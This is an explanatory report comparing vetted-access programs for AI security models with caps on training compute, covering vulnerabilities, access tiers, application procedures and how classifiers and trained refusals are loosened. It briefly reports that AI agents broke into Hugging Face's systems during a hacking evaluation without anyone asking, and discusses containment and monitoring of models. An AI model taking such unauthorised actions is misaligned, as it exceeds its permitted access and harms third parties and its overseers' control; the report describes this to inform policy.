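# Vetted access to frontier AI for security work, compared with limits on training compute

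## What are the two ways of limiting AI-aided hacking?

Vetted access programs and training-compute caps are two policies for limiting the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in hacking. In a vetted access program, an AI developer gives stronger or less restricted capabilities only to users it has checked. A training-compute cap is a limit, set by law or treaty, on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, started a vetted access program for security work in February 2026, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed in April. Training-compute caps are still a proposal, although the European Union already places legal duties on developers of models trained with more than a certain amount of computation.

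Both policies respond to frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, making it much easier to find serious flaws in well-tested software, which used to take expertise that few people had. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The people who maintain that software can use such a model to repair it, but criminals and foreign intelligence services can also use it to break in.

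### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

In one of Anthropic's examples, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old mistake in the code of OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical equipment and has a reputation as one of the most secure in the world. Anyone able to connect to a machine running OpenBSD could use the mistake to crash that machine remotely.

The mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent. A program that makes the connection and brings the machine down is an exploit, meaning working code or steps that use a vulnerability to gain an effect. Until OpenBSD's developers learned of the flaw, it was a zero-day, so called because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Anthropic reported it to them, and they issued a patch, a corrected version of the code. A patch protects only the machines whose owners install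 it.

Attackers who want to control a machine, rather than just crash it, often have to combine several vulnerabilities, each of which gets them a little further. Mythos Preview did this in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, and went from an ordinary user's rights to complete control.

*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI's February announcement of its program, uses the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" to show why wording is a poor guide to intent. The request could be the first step of a repair or of an attack. The word "my" proves little, since the source code of OpenBSD, Linux and the Firefox browser is public and anyone can paste it into a model. A defender and an attacker would also get the same correct answer, which gives the location of the flaw and explains why it is one. The difference lies in what each of them does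 after the model has answered.

Defenders need exploits too, although a request for one looks more hostile. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real and helps a maintainer decide what to fix first. Red teams, who are authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses, routinely write exploits. Security workers call a request for an exploit dual-use because it can serve defence or attack, depending on who makes it and why.

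Developers commonly stop harmful requests by training the model to refuse them or by using a classifier, a separate automated check that reads requests, outputs or model internals and flags or blocks risky ones. Both work well enough when the request makes its purpose clear, as with a plain demand to steal passwords. Dual-use requests can come from a maintainer or an intruder, so a setting strict enough to stop the intruder also stops the maintainer. The surrounding conversation sometimes helps distinguish them, for example when a user moves from a piece of code to another company's live server, but a careful attacker will leave out such clues. OpenAI acknowledged that earlier restrictions had caused friction for people working in good faith, and its remedy was to add information about who the user is, which the conversation does not contain.

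### From training to repair

A model's hacking ability passes through several stages before it harms or protects anyone, and the two policies apply at different ones.

| Stage | What happens | Policy that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer runs the computation that produces the model | Compute cap |
| Stored weights | The developer keeps the model's parameters, the numbers that training has set, on its servers | Neither directly |
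| Testing | Staff measure what the model can do, often on practice targets | Neither directly |
| Deployment | The developer decides who may use the model, and with which safeguards | Vetted access program |
| Use | Users send requests and the developer watches for abuse | Vetted access program |
| Repair | Software makers write patches and owners install them | Neither directly, though checked users supply reports of flaws |

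A cap on training compute applies earliest. If it prevents a model from being trained, nobody can steal or misuse that model, but defenders cannot use it either. A vetted access program allows the model to exist but screens who can use it, so it depends on the developer keeping the weights secure. A thief who copies the weights can run the model on other machines without passing an account check.

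The middle of the chain matters. In July 2026, during a hacking evaluation, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any customer asking them to. OpenAI cited the incident in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) as a reason to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

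By September OpenAI had put several controls on its own development work. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model GPT-6 Astra lists stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), an evaluation that can block a model from internal use, and monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sorted the company's controls by stage: sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse once customers use it. Vetting belongs to the last stage, so a company with an excellent vetting program could still lose a model's weights or let an agent escape from a test.

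The developer also doesn't control the last step, deploying patches. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, warned in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that if defenders keep working at human speed, attackers will exploit flaws faster than anyone can deploy patches. If that is right, early access to a strong model helps a defender only to the extent that flaws can be repaired in time.

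### How a compute limit works

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers use for decimal numbers. Training a large model takes so many FLOPs that people write the totals as powers of ten.

There are two usual ways to count them. One starts from the model. During training the computer processes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token it performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. This gives the approximation

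C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, N covers only those.

The other way to calculate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and the running time. Ten thousand chips, each running at 40% of a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, would complete the run above in about 35 days. An inspector who knows which chips were used, how many, and for how long can therefore check a developer's figure without seeing the model.

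The formula fits the first and traditionally largest phase of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. It fits later phases less well. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts, and a rule has to specify whether that computation counts. This matters more than it used to because, as OpenAI observed in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), advances in reasoning sometimes let the company improve models without major new training runs.

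The best-known compute threshold, 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act, triggers duties for developers but does not limit how much compute they may use. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this cumulative amount has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The developer must then notify the European Commission, but may argue that its model does not pose such a risk. Developers of models in this class must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties cover hacking, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accordingly lists cyber offence among its categories of systemic risk.

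A cap at the same figure would force the developer in the worked example to shrink the run or abandon it, however good its safeguards were and whoever its customers might be. The threshold uses compute only to decide which models deserve attention, so a badly placed number causes some unnecessary paperwork or misses a model. A cap restricts training directly, so a badly placed one either blocks harmless models or lets dangerous ones through. Advocates of a treaty cap therefore need a stronger justification for their number than the drafters of the AI Act did.

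### Differential access

Vetted access programs are a form of differential access, which means giving defenders earlier or fuller access to AI capabilities than others get. The term comes from a 2025 report. A later article by the same team in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, described differential access as a strategy for tilting the cybersecurity balance towards defence. The report set out three options, ranging from open to closed.

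- **Promote access.** For lower-risk capabilities, the developer opens the model to everyone or actively pushes it towards defenders, with early access, money or technical help. This also makes sense when freely available models are already just as good.
- **Manage access.** For capabilities of medium risk, the developer checks who its customers are and controls which functions each of them can use. More defenders benefit than under a closed scheme, at the cost of a good deal of administration and some lost adoption.
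- **Deny by default.** For the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that would give many users the offensive power of a state, only a few defenders get in, after rigorous vetting and under continuous monitoring. At the extreme, only the developer and governments have access.

The choice depends on both the model and the defender. A large security company may be able to use a powerful model safely to protect thousands of customers. A small water utility may matter a great deal but have nobody who could run the model. The owner could instead keep the model and carry out test attacks for organisations that ask for them. The utility would then receive a list of its weaknesses without having access to the model.

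The case for differential access depends on whether attackers can steal, build or download a model nearly as good as the best ones. If they can, withholding the best models from everybody leaves defenders worse off, though it does less harm if attackers have no such alternative. Besides restricting access, the original proposal asked developers to help defenders use the models. Its originators criticised the 2026 programs on this point in Lawfare. They contrasted Anthropic's small circle of partners with OpenAI's broader distribution, and wrote that neither company had a concrete strategy for the organisations that need help most.

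### How capable the models are

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework*, a set of internal rules for capabilities that could cause severe harm, to grade its models at two levels. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

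AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the High threshold for cybersecurity, which a model meets if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets the Critical threshold if it can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them without human intervention. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

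OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in about seven months. Their scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player proves a break-in by retrieving a hidden piece of text, had already risen from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025, according to *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. A later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed at that level because it could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but, in OpenAI's tests, could not combine them into a complete attack on its own. OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model on 1 September.

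The benchmark evidence for that decision is weaker than it first appears. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new set of 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days it had found itself. The expert-led trials are stronger evidence. In them, Astra produced a chain of exploits that took over a computer when a hardened browser opened a single file, and another that gave an unprivileged user of a hardened operating system administrator rights. These results are for the model with the permissions that OpenAI gives to defenders it has vetted, and the default version is more restricted.

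GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with further training for security work, followed on 5 November, also with a Critical rating. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity, and to develop working exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber succeeded 48.5% of the time on ExploitGym, where the model has to exploit a specified vulnerability in a remote target, against 32.1% for its predecessor.

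Most of these numbers come from OpenAI, which also assigns the ratings. A group of its safety leaders makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it promises to say so publicly and to keep its own safeguards more protective. Mozilla's severity ratings and fixes are better evidence, because they come from the people responsible for the software.

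### Four tests for both policies

Four threats are useful for comparing the two policies. The most familiar is a criminal who gets access by lying to pass the checks or by taking over the account of someone who passed them honestly. Vetting and monitoring are mainly meant to address this threat. A cap on training compute helps only if it keeps the available models too weak to be of much use to the criminal.

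States are harder to keep out because a government can assign skilled people to steal a model's weights, and a rich one can pay for a model of its own. Anthropic names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks. Governments may also want a say in who else gets access, which would make them gatekeepers as well as attackers.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run them outside the developer's control. When OpenAI launched its vetted access program in February 2026, it already expected that many models with strong hacking skills, some of them open-weight, would soon be widely available. No company can vet users who already have the model on their own computers. A cap on training compute could prevent such a model from being made, if the cap binds its developer.

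The last threat is unauthorised action by the model itself, which does not require a malicious user. OpenAI treats this as a separate route to severe harm, possible during internal development as well as after release. Checking a customer's identity does not ensure that the model will act only as authorised, whether the customer or the developer's own staff are using it.

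## How do the companies decide who counts as a defender?

At first, OpenAI invited people to apply and checked their identities, while Anthropic picked organisations whose software would cause the most damage if someone broke into it. By late 2026 the two programs looked similar. In both, individuals and organisations could apply for a lower access tier, but only organisations could apply for the higher tiers.

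### How the programs grew

OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 with two routes. Individuals who passed an automated identity check faced fewer restrictions when using ordinary models for security work. Teams that wanted a more permissive model could only ask OpenAI to consider inviting them.

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April and chose the members itself. It named eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave Claude Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement.

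A week later, OpenAI widened its program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams and added tiers above the basic one. Members of the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer security requests. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI said it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted "clear, objective criteria", such as the identity checks banks make on new customers, and planned to automate more of the decisions over time.

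Two days after that, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had signed up. Eight were banks or investment firms. Five (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also on Anthropic's list, so the best-known participants overlapped a good deal despite any difference in principle.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in fields that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and health care. It chose them by how much damage an attack could do, and they also had to meet its security requirements. For most of the new members, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. AFP's *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New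 Participants* (2026) reported that the first 50 or so members were mostly American companies and that Anthropic declined to name the new ones.

Choosing members by potential damage identifies the organisations whose weaknesses matter most, but it is a poor guide to how likely a member is to misuse the model. That is tolerable when the members are Apple and Microsoft. But in its June announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, and at that scale the risk of misuse would matter far more. No company can pick that many by hand, so Anthropic needed an application procedure.

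OpenAI had meanwhile made trusted access part of Daybreak, its range of security products. Daybreak launched in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026), and on 10 August OpenAI introduced two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders and offers Daybreak Red for vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing. Many defenders had faced high refusal rates on frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In November OpenAI began requiring a separate approval within Red for GPT-6 Cyber.

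Anthropic also ran a Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. On 6 October it merged this program with Glasswing, CNA reported in *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The combined program kept the name Cyber Verification Program and has three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access for authorised attacks, and Specialized Access for tests of systems such as power grids. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), Glasswing's members moved into the top tier and did not need new approval for the models they already used.

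Google stayed closer to the original Glasswing. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) offered Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber only to governments and trusted partners. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that the company had published no selection criteria. On 2 September, Google launched the Fairwind Program around a newer version of the model. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reports that the program has more than 650 participants and gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and widely used technology platforms. Participants must restrict the model to employees in their own security, incident-response or testing teams. Other Google Cloud customers can use Google's repair tool, CodeMender, with publicly available models.

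### An application to Anthropic, step by step

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page for applicants, describes the procedure as it stood at the start of December. If Claude kept blocking a software company's in-house red team from writing exploits against the company's own products, the company would apply for Red Team Access as follows.

1. An owner or administrator of the company's Claude account signs in to Anthropic's Verification Portal. It has to be the account in which the red team will use Claude, because approval doesn't carry over to the company's other accounts. Other employees shouldn't apply separately.
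2. The administrator chooses to verify as a business. Someone who verifies as an individual can receive only Defense Access.
3. The administrator gets out a passport, driving licence or national identity card. Anthropic wants the physical document, not a photocopy, and may ask for a live selfie taken with a phone. For the company, it asks for the legal name, address and business registration number.
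4. The administrator describes what the team does and how it will use Claude, and adds the evidence that Anthropic requires for the tier.
5. The company attests that it has the necessary security controls, accepts the terms and submits the application. It can't edit or withdraw the application after that.
6. Anthropic emails a decision or a request for more information.

An independent researcher applying for Defense Access has less to do. The researcher proves their identity, describes the work, attests to basic account security and accepts the terms. CNA and Help Net Security both reported in October that researchers needed a record of reporting vulnerabilities. Anthropic's December instructions set no minimum record, though they advise applicants to make sure that any links to their bug bounty profiles work. (In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its software.)

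The evidence accepted for Red Team Access depends on the kind of applicant. Several of the accepted proofs involve CVE, the public catalogue that numbers each known vulnerability and often credits whoever found it.

| Applicant | Evidence that Anthropic asks for |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | All of these: proof of a security program, such as a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (an outside audit of security management) or a paid bug bounty at least 12 months old; the team's name, leader and approximate size; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; and one proof of skill, such as certified testers, published research or a redacted test report |
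| Testing firm | Any one of these, in the firm's own name: the right to assign CVE numbers; full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams; a recent CVE credit; or a testing accreditation such as CREST |
| Smaller testing firm with none of those | All of these: business registration at least a year old; public information about its testing services; at least two testers with offensive security certifications; and a redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the past 12 months |
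| Government red team | The same as an in-house team, without the proof of a security program |

In-house teams at critical infrastructure operators must also show that they are listed in a sector registry. Anthropic prefers evidence its reviewers can check, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

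The rules for security-testing firms favour public work. A young firm with one recent CVE credit has the documents it needs, while a firm that has tested clients' private systems for five years, under contracts that forbid it to publish anything, may have no credit and would have to assemble four kinds of evidence.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, although high demand was slowing Red Team reviews in December. It sets no target for Specialized Access, for which it examines every applicant in depth with the US government. Applicants who already qualify for a lower tier get that access while they wait for a decision on a higher one. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

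An approved organisation can give Red Team Access to up to 75 people and Specialized Access to up to 25. Defense Access has no default limit. Administrators can add only members of the team named in the application. On Anthropic's developer platform, every administrator counts towards the organisation's limit, and if the organisation exceeds that limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

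All of this covers a company's work on its own systems and a researcher's own bug hunting. A penetration-testing firm that has passed the Red Team review still needs a second approval to use Claude for clients, and a separate one for each service it sells. In the usual arrangement, which Anthropic calls a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. The firm has to explain how the service runs and name a security contact and a company officer who signs off on it. Anthropic aims to answer in about a week. It also accepts applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products whose customers can prompt the model themselves. Serving customers without approval is grounds for removal.

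### What OpenAI asks for

An individual applies to OpenAI for Daybreak Blue through a setup page. The applicant must be at least 18, have a paid plan, secure the account with a physical key, and then verify their identity. OpenAI warns that finishing these steps does not guarantee approval.

Organisations apply from inside OpenAI's products. Any employee can start the application, but an administrator has to submit it. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security capabilities, the work it wants to do and the workspace it will use. Governments have a separate form. Red requires its own approval and is open only to organisations, although a few individuals have access as an exception. In August OpenAI still described both tiers as available to approved individuals.

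Anthropic lists the documents it accepts, while OpenAI's help pages give only some general factors: identity and trust checks, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability "to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgment. A large security vendor will satisfy it more easily than a person who maintains one obscure software library, even if much of the internet depends on that library. This factor also fits poorly with OpenAI's promise in April to rely on objective criteria.

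The companies also differ in how they treat applicants they refuse. In August OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification, and its support staff could not overturn or explain a result. Around the same time, OpenAI discovered a fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual accounts affected. It apologised and invited some of the account holders to reapply under the current rules, without promising to restore their access. Anthropic wrote in an earlier version of its help page that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake, but they can apply again after seven days.

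Neither company lets members pass their access on to customers. Anthropic offers testing firms a second approval, while OpenAI sends companies that want to serve customers to a separate program, where it works with security firms and consultancies to build its models into their products and services. OpenAI also says that a contract or purchase alone does not secure access to Daybreak.

### What each check establishes

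OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that widening access safely requires the company to be more confident about who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. An application form is much more useful for checking the first of these than the other two.

A photo ID and a live selfie connect an account to a real person. The company can then ban that person rather than an email address, and investigators have a name to start from. But an ID doesn't show what its owner does for a living, and a criminal with a genuine passport can pass, as can someone paid to lend their identity to a criminal.

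Max Justicz, the technology chief of a robotics start-up and a security researcher in his spare time, told TechCrunch that he joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. He gave GPT-5.6 Sol some code in which he had once found a flaw and asked it to find others at least as serious. Two hours later he had a vulnerability that could have let an attacker take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. He reported it, and the maintainers issued a patch (Fernholz, *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*). A program that required a security job or a certificate might have turned Justicz away, but one that accepted a photo of a driving licence would also have admitted someone who planned to sell the flaw.

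When an organisation applies, Anthropic verifies the organisation and the person applying, but not everyone who will use the model. An administrator then adds colleagues. On the Team plan, approval for Defense Access automatically extends to every user. For Red Team Access, the organisation must attest that it carries out background checks. Anthropic is in effect leaving the employer to vet its staff, so the vetting works only as well as the employer's hiring and supervision.

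Certifications, CVE credits and conference talks are evidence of competence. Competence matters because an unskilled user can flood maintainers with false reports or crash a live system during a test. But criminals can be competent too, and they can take the same exams. A skill requirement also means that any malicious applicant who gets past the other checks is able to do serious damage.

An applicant's authority over the target is harder to document than its identity. A business registration shows that a company exists, and a listing in a sector registry shows that it runs a water system or a power network. But permission to attack a system covers a particular target for a particular period, and the owner can withdraw it. A testing firm's old statement of work proves that a client once hired it, but isn't evidence that it has permission to test the next target. Most tests also take place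 after the application, so Anthropic has in-house and government red teams confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand, which is a promise about future behaviour.

The companies cannot establish an applicant's intent from documents. Applicants describe their own purposes, and although they accept legal terms, the threat of losing access or being sued is a stronger deterrent for people with a business and a reputation to protect. A review also cannot predict whether an approved employee will later misuse the access out of resentment, or whether a thief will use the account from a stolen laptop. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access*, its form for organisations, that it does not expect the extra information to prevent all misuse and that it also relies on its other safeguards.

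The checks still help somewhat against casual criminals, because someone who wants to try out a hacking idea now has to provide a real identity, or a convincing fake, to get more useful help from the model. They help much less against a patient attacker who can register a company and wait a year, by which time it would genuinely meet several of the requirements for a small testing firm.

### The charge of gatekeeping

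In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* set out the main fairness objection. For decades, security firms had competed mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Access to the strongest models is now another advantage, and two AI companies decide who gets it. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Selective access also benefits the labs commercially, because they can sell dangerous capabilities while keeping them from the public. Both companies were considering stock market listings at the time.

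The labs also compete with some of the firms they vet. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests repairs, and since August its scans have run on Mythos 5. A security firm needs Anthropic's approval to offer a similar product using Mythos 5, so Anthropic controls when a rival can start. Neither Anthropic's product nor a rival's can let customers prompt the model directly.

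The objection became weaker in October. Anthropic now publishes criteria, accepts applications from anyone with a paid plan, and sets target times for most reviews. A firm preparing an application can see which criteria it doesn't meet, which it couldn't do in April, when Anthropic was choosing members privately.

Anthropic's early choices still matter, however. The organisations it picked for Glasswing moved straight into the highest tier, while a newcomer must show why Red Team Access isn't enough and then go through an in-depth review with no deadline. Running critical infrastructure doesn't qualify an organisation by itself, although in June Anthropic had explained its choice of Glasswing members by the damage an attack could do. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large projects of this kind, but in December it was still running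 admissions itself.

The rules most disadvantage people who do offensive work outside large organisations. An independent researcher can't apply for the upper tier at either company, whatever their record. Anthropic requires smaller testing firms to have at least two certified testers, which excludes a lone consultant unless their business has a CVE credit or one of the other proofs. Open-source maintainers can apply to both companies as individuals, but they may be volunteers who look after a widely used program in the evenings. Even a two-day review is extra work for them, and they then have to find time to use the model.

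### Credits, grants and indirect access

OpenAI's first answer to the gatekeeping charge is that individuals can join. That is a reasonable answer for Blue, and Justicz is an example of the good it can do. But the offer has become less generous as models have improved, because OpenAI keeps standard safeguards on its newest models for individual Blue members. *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that some researchers say this leaves those members worse off than attackers who run open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

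Price is another barrier. Justicz spent about $5,000 of his own money to find several exploits. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel with GPT-6 Cyber cost $1.2 million, according to the same TechCrunch reporting. A small organisation may therefore pass the checks but be unable to afford serious use unless a lab subsidises it.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing's participants. Once those were used up, Mythos Preview would cost them $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security bodies, including $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. In August it set up the Defender Advantage Fund, with $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers secure their software. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026),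 the fund is starting with a small number of large pilot grants. Most volunteer maintainers will therefore benefit only if one of the funded organisations chooses to work on their project.

OpenAI has supported defenders through its Cybersecurity Grant Program since 2023 and committed $10 million in credits to the program in February 2026. The first recipients of those credits included Trail of Bits, a security research firm that now also works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet. In that scheme, experts check the model's findings and test patches before maintainers decide what to accept. OpenAI says the scheme has 41 open-source projects under review, and that its credits and direct support for open-source security total $17 million.

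On 3 September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) made a much larger commitment of $1 billion, which the company wanted defenders to use within six months. It gives priority to American water and electricity operators, state and local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, with partner countries to come later. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI had already offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits and technical help. OpenAI is also piloting training for water-system and public-sector staff with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of American public bodies.

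The $1 billion is hard to value. In September OpenAI said it included training, technical support and partnerships as well as subsidised access, but its *Daybreak* page later described it only as $1 billion in credits. Credits are a discount on OpenAI's own product, so they probably cost the company less than their face value. They may also attract customers who keep paying after the subsidy ends. The credits would still help a water utility with no security budget, if it were accepted. According to OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, expressing interest guarantees neither funding nor access to a model.

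In early September the programs reached only a small part of the group that Anthropic had described in June. OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, Google reported more than 650 participants, and Glasswing had about 200 members. Even if none of these overlapped, the total was fewer than 3,000, plus some thousands of individuals, while the estimated need was in the hundreds of thousands. Anthropic's October expansion will have added more, but to close the gap the labs would have to admit applicants far faster, which would leave less time to examine evidence beyond a photo ID and a registration number.

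Security products avoid some of this trade-off. A hospital that buys a scanning tool built on Mythos receives a list of suggested patches but can't prompt the model, so neither the hospital nor an intruder who takes over its account can ask for an exploit. OpenAI's partners had announced more than 35 such products and services by September. The lab has to vet the vendor but not the hospital, and the vendor's approval becomes more valuable with each customer it serves this way.

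## What does each level of access unlock?

Once a customer is approved, the model does some of the work it used to decline, and how much depends on the tier. Anthropic supplies the same Claude models in all three of its tiers but varies their safeguards. OpenAI loosens the safeguards on its general-purpose models in Daybreak Blue, and in Daybreak Red it supplies separate models it has trained for security work.

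### Two layers of safeguards

A classifier may block a risky request or the model's answer to it. If the classifier lets the request through, the model may still refuse.

A developer can switch a classifier off for one account and leave it on for everyone else. Trained refusals are harder to loosen because they are part of the model's parameters. The developer can train a new version that refuses less, as OpenAI did for Daybreak Red, or train a model whose strictness it can adjust. OpenAI can adjust GPT-6 Astra in one direction, by making it refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

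Removing one layer may change little, because the other often stops the same requests. Suppose a classifier would stop 900 out of 1,000 requests and the model would refuse 900. If these are the same 900, the user gets 100 answers whether or not the developer removes the classifier. If the layers work independently, the user gets about 10 answers with both and 100 with only one.

OpenAI published an example of this in August. The request was for a program that bypasses the permission prompts of Keychain, the password store on Apple computers, and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. Cookies can keep a user logged in to websites, so a red team might want such a program to show what an intruder could take from an employee's laptop, and a thief might want it to steal them. GPT-5.6 Sol refused under its normal safeguards and again with Daybreak Blue, which removes what OpenAI calls system-level safeguards.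 GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier model in Daybreak Red, also refused. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained further to reduce refusals, answered.

Anthropic gives less detail about which layer it loosens. Its help page says that each tier adjusts the safeguards, but that members may still encounter model refusals and classifier blocks on work their tier allows.

### What each tier permits

Much security work needs no approval. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's generally available models can review code, patch known flaws, sort security alerts and look for vulnerabilities in the user's own source code. The general release of GPT-6 Astra also handles defensive tasks, although OpenAI keeps some of the model's hacking capabilities from ordinary users, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains.

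The tiers add to this baseline. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that on 5 November OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer and let more organisations, as well as individual researchers, get early access to Astra through Blue.

| Tier | Permitted work | Models | What stays blocked or forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, building ways to detect attacks, checking and ranking vulnerabilities | Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Penetration testing and other offensive work |
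| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Also authorised penetration tests, simulated attacks, and development of exploits and offensive tools | The same | Actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Also authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers, and research into the most severe techniques | The same | The fewest blocks of the three tiers |
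| All Anthropic tiers | | | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which make a service unavailable), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Vulnerability discovery, code review, malware analysis, incident response, patch validation | General-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol; early access to GPT-6 Astra for some members | Highly dual-use requests that the model has learned to refuse, such as attacks on live systems |
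| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Authorised vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing | GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber for selected customers | For GPT-6 Cyber, limits on requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure or essential services |
| Both OpenAI tiers | | | Work that the customer has no authority to do |

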